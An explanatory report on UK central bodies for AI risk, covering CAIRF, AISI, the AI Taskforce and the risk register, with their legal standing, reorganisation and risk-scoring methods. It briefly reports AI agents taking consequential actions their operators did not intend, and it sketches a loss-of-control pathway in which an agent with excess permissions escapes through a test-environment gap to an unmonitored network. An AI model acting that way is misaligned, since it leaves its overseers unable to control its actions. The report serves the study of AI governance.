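# Central government units for AI risk: their design in the UK and comparable countries, and how they prepare for future risks

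## What a central AI risk unit is, and how the UK manages national risks

A central AI risk unit is a government body that tracks, assesses or prepares for risks from artificial intelligence (AI) across all sectors, unlike a sector regulator, which supervises one field such as medicines, finance or energy. The UK created its first such units in 2023. The United States, the European Union and several other countries have set up their own, with different powers and in different parts of government. Some test AI models, some keep lists of risks, and some do little more than bring together officials from several departments.

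The case for a central AI risk unit starts from the fact that customers use a single general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks, so one release can create risks in several sectors at once. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software and at guiding a novice through laboratory work. Its release would make it easier to attack banks and to grow a dangerous pathogen, and would expose hospitals and water companies that never bought it. The bank supervisor would see trouble at banks, the health department would watch for disease, and the cyber agency would count intrusions. None of them would be monitoring the model itself, and each might mistake a shared cause for a problem in its own sector. *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026) is a small sign of this overlap. In it, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),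 the UK's cyber defence agency, wrote about AI models to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise finance.

### The risks in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The dangers officials and researchers associate with these models fall roughly into four kinds: misuse, accidents, loss of control and slow damage to society.

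Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model makes easier. Cyber attacks are the clearest current example. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) notes that AI can automate the launch of attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The background level of attacks is already high. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the NCSC classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

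AI can cause accidents without an attacker, either because a system fails or because someone uses it where a failure would be too serious. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) urged the government to draw red lines around functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent, where humans should stay in charge and autonomous systems should not be used.

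Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop them. The Cabinet Office describes it similarly in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) and wants essential services such as hospitals and utilities to be better protected against it. It is uncertain how well developers could prevent it. The Straits Times reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

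Slow damage happens through effects on jobs, the economy and public trust. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the example of realistic fake images and video that spread false news and could divide communities.

Experts do not agree on which of these deserves attention first. Janjeva and colleagues contrast AI with climate science, where most researchers agree on the main dangers even if they differ over remedies. A government team listing AI risks has no such consensus to rely on. Janjeva and colleagues therefore sort risks by the stage at which they arise: design, training and testing; immediate use; and the longer-term spread of AI through society. This helps show who can act. Once a bank or hospital is using a model, its regulator has some power to intervene, but while a company is still training that model, hardly anyone outside the company does.

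### Four jobs

"Managing AI risk" covers at least four jobs, and governments often give them to different bodies.

Foreseeing means working out which dangers are on the way, by testing new models, forecasting, or keeping up with the research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran UK AI policy until the government abolished it in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, DSIT's minister said the things to prepare for included "the possibility of very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security.

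Assessing a risk means judging how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The results are usually recorded in a register. In autumn 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), a team of policymakers and AI experts. The team maintains an AI risk register that covers national security, the economy and society, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

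Coordinating means finding someone to deal with each risk and making sure they do. CAIRF also helps with this by identifying risk owners across government, according to an earlier answer with the same title, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A risk owner is the person or body answerable for reducing a listed risk. Such coordination often depends on voluntary cooperation. For example, the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* "encourages" departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with CAIRF.

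Responding covers the hours and days after something goes wrong, and for AI it is the newest of the four. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. It was concerned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments have designed their procedures for.

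These jobs need different resources, so a body can do one well and another badly. Testing a model takes machine-learning engineers and access to the developer's systems. Coordination takes an official whom other departments cannot ignore, and response takes staff who are on call at all hours. The list leaves out prevention because that is mostly the job of developers and whoever has legal power over them, although in 2024 DSIT accepted responsibility for measures against AI risks that cut across fields.

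### The UK's ordinary machinery for national risks

The UK's AI bodies were set up alongside a much older system for managing risks such as floods, pandemics, terrorism and power cuts. That system is built around the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and covers the most serious acute risks to the country and its interests overseas. According to the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025), officials now revise the assessment several times a year, and eight standing panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, challenge their judgements. The public version is the National Risk Register, whose current edition (UK Government, 2026) came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each risk, officials and experts write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly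 unlikely extremes, and planners then prepare for that scenario.

Each risk in the classified assessment has a lead government department, which is responsible for planning for it and responding if it happens. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) divides this work into six phases: anticipation, assessment, prevention and mitigation, preparation, response, and recovery. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, chooses the lead, usually the department that already makes policy in the field. The Treasury, for instance, makes policy on financial services and so also leads on disruption to them. The lead can change during an emergency. Under the 2023 scheme, the environment department led the response to serious flooding and the department for housing and communities led the recovery. The lead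 department must also identify the other departments and bodies involved and settle who does what.

The UK Government (2025) told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it made the Cabinet Office co-owner of catastrophic risks after the pandemic, and that an internal plan for each of these risks divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

The published 2023 list of lead departments covers 46 types of emergency and does not include an AI emergency, though the government left out a small number of entries on security grounds. Under this system, responsibility for an AI incident appears to depend on its effects. An AI-driven attack that stopped payments would fall to the Treasury, and one that brought down telephone networks would have fallen to DSIT. If an incident did both and it was unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office would advise the Prime Minister on the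 choice and coordinate the response in the meantime. In Hansard's *National Resilience Planning* (2026), a Cabinet Office minister promised that departments would receive updated guidance during 2026.

The UK government also distinguishes between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a fire, flood or terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk builds up over years, gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, and usually calls for a change of policy. Chronic risks also make acute ones more likely or more severe, as climate change does with floods. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26 of them under seven themes.

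The UK treats AI as a chronic risk. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's separate AI risk register covered loss of control. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the next edition, published in July, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. That edition presents AI as something that makes attacks easier, while the accompanying guide still gives the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. Risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the acute risks they manage.

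The chronic label suits AI's effect on employment or public trust, but it is poorly suited to a runaway group of AI agents, which would be a sudden event requiring people to act within hours. Because AI can produce both kinds of risk, officials who have to put it in one category will misclassify some of its risks.

### Managing AI by sector or from the centre

Instead of creating a central unit, a government can leave AI to the bodies that already oversee each field. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the bank supervisor deals with AI in lending. The United States relies heavily on this design through its sector risk management agencies, each responsible for the security of one critical infrastructure sector.

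Dame Angela Eagle, the UK's Security Minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that, for emergencies in general, risk belongs with "the people who know the most about the sector" and have the widest contacts in it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She argued that a separate national body would have to be ready for everything without the specialist knowledge. In her previous post at the environment department, during the supply crisis that followed war in the Middle East, she questioned farm suppliers about fertiliser prices and likely shortages, and passed what she learned to the government's central crisis committee. A team without those contacts would have struggled even to know whom to invite. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official who appeared with her, added that if resilience has a wholly distinct system, everyone else starts to regard it as a separate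 task rather than part of their own work.

Much of this carries over to AI. Whether an error rate is tolerable in a tool that reads medical scans depends on what doctors do with the results, and a health regulator is far better placed to know that than a team in Whitehall. Janjeva and colleagues wanted more cross-sector action but accepted that many measures have to address particular uses in particular sectors.

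They argued for going further because, if general-purpose models kept advancing rapidly, it might become impossible to predict all the resulting risks sector by sector, and government would need to act earlier, on how companies develop and first release certain models. Capabilities have advanced rapidly since. A central unit can look for risks that no sector is responsible for, such as loss of control, and for cases where one model causes problems in several sectors. It can also pool scarce experts. According to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AISI has over a hundred technical experts, and it is hard to imagine every regulator hiring a team like that. Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without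 anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports having experts inside the state but leaves open whether they should work in a central unit.

Eagle's case depends on the sector having the relevant knowledge, as it does with fertiliser. For a frontier model, the knowledge is split between developers and a few outside testers, who know what the model can do, and hospitals, banks and their regulators, who know what would break. Neither design brings this knowledge together by itself, and the UK has ended up with a mixture in which central bodies test and assess while departments own most of the risks. Even Eagle told the committee that the Cabinet Office leads on catastrophic risks that run across sectors. The mixture is weakest at the handover, when a department has to take responsibility for acting on a warning from the centre.

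The names of the five UK bodies that matter most here are easy to confuse. The AI Taskforce of July 2026 is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. It belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), a new central office described in the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. According to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, its remit is largely growth and better public services. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a more scientific mission, which is to give governments an understanding of the risks of advanced AI. For resilience, the Cabinet Office describes a COBR Directorate, named after the government's crisis committee, but the Lords transcript from the same week in July 2026 gives Hargreaves's title as Director, Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

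| Body | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) | Keeps the government's AI risk register, monitors the risks on it and identifies their owners | Department for Science, Innovation & Technology |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Researches the risks of advanced AI, and develops and tests ways to reduce them | AI Security Institute |
| AI Taskforce | Directs the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and the use of AI in public services | Civil Service World |
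| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Leads the UK's defence against cyber threats | POST |
| Cabinet Office resilience teams (COBR Directorate) | Run the overall resilience system, from long-term preparation to crisis response | Cabinet Office |

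## Where the UK's AI risk bodies sit in government and what they may do

None of the AI bodies the UK has set up since 2023 is based on an Act of Parliament. Ministers created them by announcement, and have renamed, split and moved them in the same way. This let the government assemble a testing team well before any bill could have passed. It also means the bodies can do only what companies and other departments agree to, and that a new prime minister can rearrange them without a vote.

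### One taskforce becomes several teams

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the plan for central AI risk work in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five common principles to AI, at first without any new legal duty to do so. The government proposed its own "central functions" for work that made little sense for each regulator to do alone. Officials would assess risks across sectors, scan for new ones, monitor whether the arrangement was working and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would have no authority over the regulators. CAIRF, which DSIT set up in autumn 2023, does the risk assessment. In 2024 a House of Lords committee was still calling for "speedier resourcing" of the central support teams, according to the trade body techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

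Model testing began separately. In April 2023 the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a taskforce to research the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's own capabilities. It was first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). In November, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The chair of a Lords committee complained of "continual name changes" in evidence published by UK Parliament.

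The November change gave safety research and evaluation to the new institute, and left the search for public sector uses and the effort to build up UK capabilities in DSIT as policy work. CAIRF was also in DSIT. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, the institute would supply CAIRF with up-to-date information from the frontier of AI development. CAIRF would then work out what the institute's findings about AI models meant for the country and who should act on them.

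Under its founding paper, AISI evaluates advanced AI systems, does basic safety research and passes information between companies, governments and the public. It is not a regulator, and it does not decide what the rules should be, certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. DSIT acknowledged that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities or fail to prove that its safeguards work, so the testing could not have supported a government certificate of safety. AISI's access was also uncertain from the start, because the leading developers had pledged priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce and the government said only that it would seek the same for AISI.

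### The change of name in 2025

In February 2025 the Labour government's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute* that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. He added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute would also work more closely with the NCSC, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and would test models from any country, whether open or closed.

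Kyle was only partly right to present the new name as a better description of priorities the team had always had. The 2023 paper listed four areas for early evaluation, one of which was AI's effect on society, including biased outputs, psychological harm and damage to democracy. At the launch, the government had promised to look at everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Loss of control stayed in the remit in 2025, and Kyle warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their users. Bias largely dropped out of the remit, and Kyle said DSIT would deal with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme to support technical and social remedies, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems work as they should.

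Kyle needed only a written statement to Parliament to make this change. In its accounting officer system statement of 14 July, DSIT (2026) listed the agencies and other bodies attached to the department and explained that some owe their existence and a degree of independence to Acts of Parliament. The list included the Met Office, the Information Commissioner's Office and the research funder UK Research and Innovation, but not AISI, which was a directorate of the core department. AISI reported through the department's senior officials to the permanent secretary, like any other policy team.

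### The reorganisation of July 2026

Eight days after DSIT issued that statement, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced the department's abolition. The GOV.UK page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records that it existed until 2026 and that three departments share its work. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms, online safety, misinformation and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI.

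OPMC, the new central office, houses the AI Taskforce, the Prime Minister's own staff at No 10, the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and cabinet, and a new branch called No 10 North, which handles regional growth. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, is the senior minister there. The Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the Taskforce itself reports to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. According to the UK Government, Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends cabinet. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* notes that he also holds a post in BIST. It is unclear from the announcements who prevails if the chair and the minister disagree.

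Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister, so he knows both the subject and the departments he has to persuade. He also chairs a development project between Oxford and Cambridge.

The fact sheet places the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the Cabinet Office, and the press release on the Taskforce places it in OPMC. The two are compatible because OPMC contains core parts of the Cabinet Office. In late 2026, AISI's own website still carried an outdated description of the institute as a directorate of DSIT. The same description appears beneath the online notice of de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI's directors sent in November.

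One official, Jade Leung, has roles in both AISI and the AI Taskforce. She had been the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. At the end of September 2026 she gave up those full-time jobs for personal reasons and became Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She combines the new roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised to appoint a new Prime Minister's adviser "in due course", so the post, which was meant to support the Taskforce, was about to fall vacant two months after the Taskforce was announced.

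No published source records where CAIRF went, and neither the fact sheet nor the announcement of the Taskforce mentions it. Officials most likely treated it as part of AI strategy, in which case it moved to the Cabinet Office, but the government could also have placed a small risk team in BIST or the culture department. This matters because officials need to know whom to contact to report a risk or dispute their ownership of one. The Government Digital Service, which encourages departments in its toolkit to share their AI risk logs with CAIRF, has itself moved to the culture department.

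The latest body is the AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 with himself as chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one can settle disputes between departments, whereas CAIRF or AISI could only report them.

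| Body | Place in government, December 2026 | Legal basis | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRF | Not announced; in DSIT until July 2026 | No statute | Keep the risk register and identify risk owners; it relies on departments to cooperate |
| AISI | Cabinet Office, within OPMC | No statute | Test models that developers share, do research and advise ministers; it cannot demand a model or block a release |
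| AI Taskforce | OPMC | No statute | Direct AI strategy and public sector adoption, on the authority of the Prime Minister and the AI minister |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Cabinet, chaired by the Prime Minister | Convention | Make decisions that bind all departments |
| NCSC | Part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Intelligence Services Act 1994, which sets out GCHQ's functions | Advise and assist on cyber security; it is not a regulator |

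### Access by consent

AISI can test models only when developers agree. It has no legal power to compel them, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of the MPs who scrutinise BIST, came to the same view in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when a company and the government's testers disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports, and restrict or halt a deployment.

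AISI's access to developers' models has already failed at least once. In 2024 another Commons committee, on science and technology, was worried by reports that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies' access arrangements with AISI resumed after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The companies' goodwill towards AISI made no difference in this case because a foreign government had intervened.

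Labour ministers had promised a law on AI. In response to the science committee's 2024 report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This would have made AISI harder to abolish, but would not necessarily have given it the power to demand a model from a developer.

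The bill has not appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By October 2026 ministers were struggling to agree how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). That December, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before introducing an AI law at home.

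Another bill may provide some of the missing powers. In October 2026 the government tabled a late clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. It would reach them through the supply chain, since the government could treat a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on the model. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. It is unclear whether the clause will become law. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the bill had yet to pass and listed its main provisions without mentioning any power over AI developers.

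Six days later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that the UK might lose access to the best models if it tried, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also feared that creating a regulator would end AISI's early access to American systems.

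This fear is reasonable for testing before release. A UK statute cannot easily force a company in California to send over a model it has not yet offered in Britain, and in September the White House showed that it was willing to hold models back. It is less reasonable for duties that apply once a model is on sale in the UK, such as reporting incidents, because a company could escape those only by giving up British customers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST committee, similarly says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

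Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, offers some evidence of how much regulation reduces access to AI models. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction for the British delays, but a frontier AI law cannot have caused them because the UK had none. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU is a better guide to the effect of such a law, though it could have other causes. It suggests a modest reduction in access to ordinary releases, but it doesn't show how developers would treat AISI's privileged early access.

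### Close to the prime minister or inside a department

The government justified moving AI to the centre mainly by arguing that a unit clearly answerable to the Prime Minister has the authority to achieve what an ordinary team cannot. Narayan stressed that AI now had a place at the cabinet table. Dunlop criticises the reorganisation in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, but accepts that DSIT struggled at first to gain influence across Whitehall.

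The events of late November 2026 are the best evidence so far for the move. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read parts of their letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. The parts he read included the directors' belief, held with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace "the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had the letter published and announced the Cabinet committee the same day. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a review of every department's cyber defences after the attack on the work and pensions ministry. A technology secretary could have asked for such a review, but colleagues could have refused much more easily.

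AISI's move to the centre of government may have had little to do with this speed. Burnham was already preparing to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, he had been speaking to the heads of AI companies, and a cyber attack had just hit one of his departments. Sunak gave the subject at least as much attention in 2023, when he hosted the Bletchley summit and the institute was in DSIT. Leung's earlier dual role also shows that an institute official could advise the Prime Minister in person without the whole organisation moving. A prime minister interested in AI can hear from AISI wherever it is. Being at the centre helps most with the follow-up, when other departments have to change what they are doing.

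Dunlop objects mainly to the upheaval. Breaking up a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay alignment and lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. She also thinks the new arrangement splits work that belonged together. DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas Narayan now works across two departments, neither of which hosts the Government Digital Service. A place at the centre does not guarantee influence either, as the digital service had struggled to modernise departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office. She thinks Burnham should have given DSIT the backing it needed.

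Much of this criticism concerns digital services and growth, and it applies less directly to AI risk. AISI's researchers can test models wherever they are based. The danger is greater for work that depends on routine and contacts, such as keeping a register up to date or reminding a department that it owns a risk. CAIRF does this kind of work, and it is a poor sign that the government has not given its location, when the first announcement gave AISI's.

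Another worry is that a unit that relies on the prime minister's authority loses it when he turns to more urgent matters or leaves office. AISI's record since 2023 gives some reassurance about changes of prime minister. It began under Sunak, took its present name under Keir Starmer and moved under Burnham, and all three kept it. DSIT, a full department with its own secretary of state, lasted just over three years, so placing AI risk work in a department would not have protected it from reorganisation. A statute would have offered more protection, because ministers would have needed Parliament's consent to abolish the body or change its purpose.

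### Adoption and safety under one roof

The July reorganisation put AISI in the same office, under the same minister, as the team responsible for spreading AI through public services. This partly reverses the government's decision in November 2023 to separate safety research from the search for new uses. It is a smaller change from the arrangement under DSIT, which also housed both kinds of work but had many other responsibilities.

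There are sound reasons to keep them close. A department choosing an AI system for benefit claims or hospital records should know what AISI has learned about its weaknesses, and Leung's role as the Taskforce's security adviser provides a way to share that knowledge. The founding paper of 2023 argued that safer AI would make wider use possible. The BIST committee similarly warned in 2026 that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

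The two aims can conflict. Suppose AISI found a serious flaw in a model that the Taskforce was about to introduce across the civil service. AISI would be warning the same minister who has promised results from adoption. He might well act on the warning, but he would have a reason to hope the flaw was minor, and AISI could not stop the rollout itself.

The government's chosen model, the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, avoided this conflict. It aimed to secure Covid-19 vaccines for the UK, help supply other countries and strengthen the UK's vaccine capacity for future pandemics. It ordered several candidates before anyone knew which would work. The medicines regulator, a separate body with legal powers, decided whether they were safe and could have refused any of them, so the taskforce could pursue speed without also having to judge the risks. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator in the UK.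 The taskforce is also weak evidence for where in government an AI unit should sit, because it was in the business department while its chair reported to the prime minister.

Unlike the vaccine effort, AI strategy has no clear end point, and success in the AI Taskforce's aims of "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation" is hard to measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a more immediate danger in the competition for scarce staff. They warn AISI against leading the deployment of AI in the public sector, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. A minister under pressure to improve public services will be tempted to borrow these staff, and no law reserves their time for safety work.

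## The risk register: how AI risks are listed, scored and given owners

CAIRF's main tool is the AI risk register, the government's list of ways AI could harm the UK. The government does not appear to have published it. Public information about it comes from a February 2024 policy paper, a few ministerial answers to MPs and some guidance for civil servants. These sources explain roughly how CAIRF works but give none of its scores.

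In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered an MP's question about loss of control of AI. He said that the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had scenarios for it in the AI risk register, while the National Risk Register referred to AI as a chronic risk. The scenarios set out specific ways in which people might lose control of AI, whereas the chronic risk label treats AI as a slow trend.

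### From first warning to owner

CAIRF needs staff who can identify risks to list. According to DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation on its white paper, the department recruited people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to examine cross-cutting AI risks continuously. Their best sources on loss of control are AISI's tests and reports of real incidents, several of which occurred in the summer of 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend, in cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each case, the agent worked for hours or days on a task its operators had set and decided on its own how to do it.

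CAIRF then turns the concern into scenarios. In September 2026, the Government Digital Service told departments that CAIRF was preparing common scenarios and mapping their causes, so that others could address causes rather than symptoms. A causal map for loss of control might start with an agent that has more permissions than it needs, continue through a gap in a test environment, and end at an unmonitored outside network. Each step suggests a different remedy, and often a different person to carry it out.

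Much less is known about how CAIRF assesses a risk. Saqib Bhatti, answering for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in February 2024, said that CAIRF "conducts central risk assessment", but he did not mention a scale, a time period or a method for combining expert opinions. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Narayan, answering for the same department the following month, pointed to AISI's work.

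Loss of control is harder to assign to an owner than most AI risks, because no department normally deals with runaway AI agents. Bhatti said that departments and regulators would respond to AI risks within their remits, and that DSIT would handle measures that cut across those remits. This made DSIT the obvious owner of loss of control until the government abolished the department. The Cabinet Office, which took over AI strategy and AISI, is now the most likely owner.

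Once a risk has an owner, CAIRF monitors it. The 2024 paper also gave the team the job of evaluating whether measures taken by government and regulators were working. For loss of control, that would mean assessing whether developers' safeguards and the UK's own defences had made an incident less likely since the last review. This is demanding work for a team that depends on other people's cooperation, and the government does not seem to have released any results.

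### What became of the 2024 plans

DSIT wanted the register to be "a single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, government departments and outside groups. It would help officials find risks that fell between regulators' remits or that existing rules dealt with badly. The department planned to run a targeted consultation in 2024 to check whether the list was complete. It was also considering a risk management framework like the one from the US standards agency, NIST.

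The department recruited the team and built the register, but there is no public record of the consultation taking place or of anyone publishing a list of the gaps between regulators. The most detailed public list of gaps in the UK's arrangements came from a committee of MPs in November 2026. On the framework, the Government Digital Service has published a toolkit for public bodies, but it covers only the AI they use themselves, not AI in the wider economy.

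Outside groups cannot use a register as a source of truth if they cannot read it. Regulators and departments may well have access, in which case DSIT met the aim for them. There are good reasons to keep some entries secret, since a detailed scenario for an AI-assisted attack could help an attacker. But the government already handles this for national risks by keeping one version classified and publishing another. Similarly, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has published a *Health Security Risk Assessment*, which compares a selection of health threats and is designed to complement the National Risk Register. CAIRF could publish a shortened AI register in the same way. Outside researchers could then tell it what was missing, which was the purpose of the consultation.

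### How departments' own logs are meant to reach CAIRF

CAIRF also hopes to learn about risks from departments. Under the toolkit, a department that wants to use an AI system sets up a team, ideally led by an AI governance officer, to go through questions in nine categories, including security, fairness and legal compliance. The team scores each risk, decides how to treat it and records the result in a workbook. The Government Digital Service then encourages the department to keep a central log of its AI risks and share it with the digital service and CAIRF. CAIRF can use these logs to decide which causes are most worth mapping.

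The guidance only "encourages" departments to send in their logs, so a busy department can ignore the request, and one that has had an embarrassing failure has a reason to. The guidance was published on 8 September 2026 but still places CAIRF in DSIT, which no longer existed by then. At one point it also calls the team the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team", so an official who wanted to send in a log would first have to find out where the team was.

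Even a complete set of logs would cover only the AI that government uses. A benefits office might log the risk that a chatbot gives claimants bad advice, but it would have no reason to log the risk that an agent escapes from a developer's test environment. The logs would be most useful for spotting departments that depend on the same model. Each department would see the model's supplier as one of several it uses, and only someone with all the logs could see how much of government would fail at once if that model failed.

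CAIRF could not simply copy the departments' scores into a national list, because the two systems use different scales.

| Likelihood score | National Risk Register 2026 | AI Risk Management Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 80% |

A risk with a 10% chance of happening scores 4 on the national scale and 2 in the toolkit. Each scale suits its purpose, since software projects go wrong far more often than countries suffer national emergencies. The toolkit's likelihood table gives no time period, so a reader cannot tell whether 10% is the chance this year or over the life of the system.

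The toolkit then multiplies likelihood by impact, which gives rare disasters oddly low scores. A catastrophe with a 4% chance of happening gets 1 × 5 = 5 points, the same as a negligible nuisance that is almost certain to occur. Teams may add weights to correct for this. The problem hardly matters for an office chatbot, but it is serious for the kind of risk CAIRF is meant to address.

### How the National Risk Register scores a risk

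The lead government department scores each national risk after writing a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The likelihood score applies to that scenario, not to the hazard in general. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines it as the percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. The top likelihood band starts at 25% because all the risks in the underlying classified assessment are fairly unlikely.

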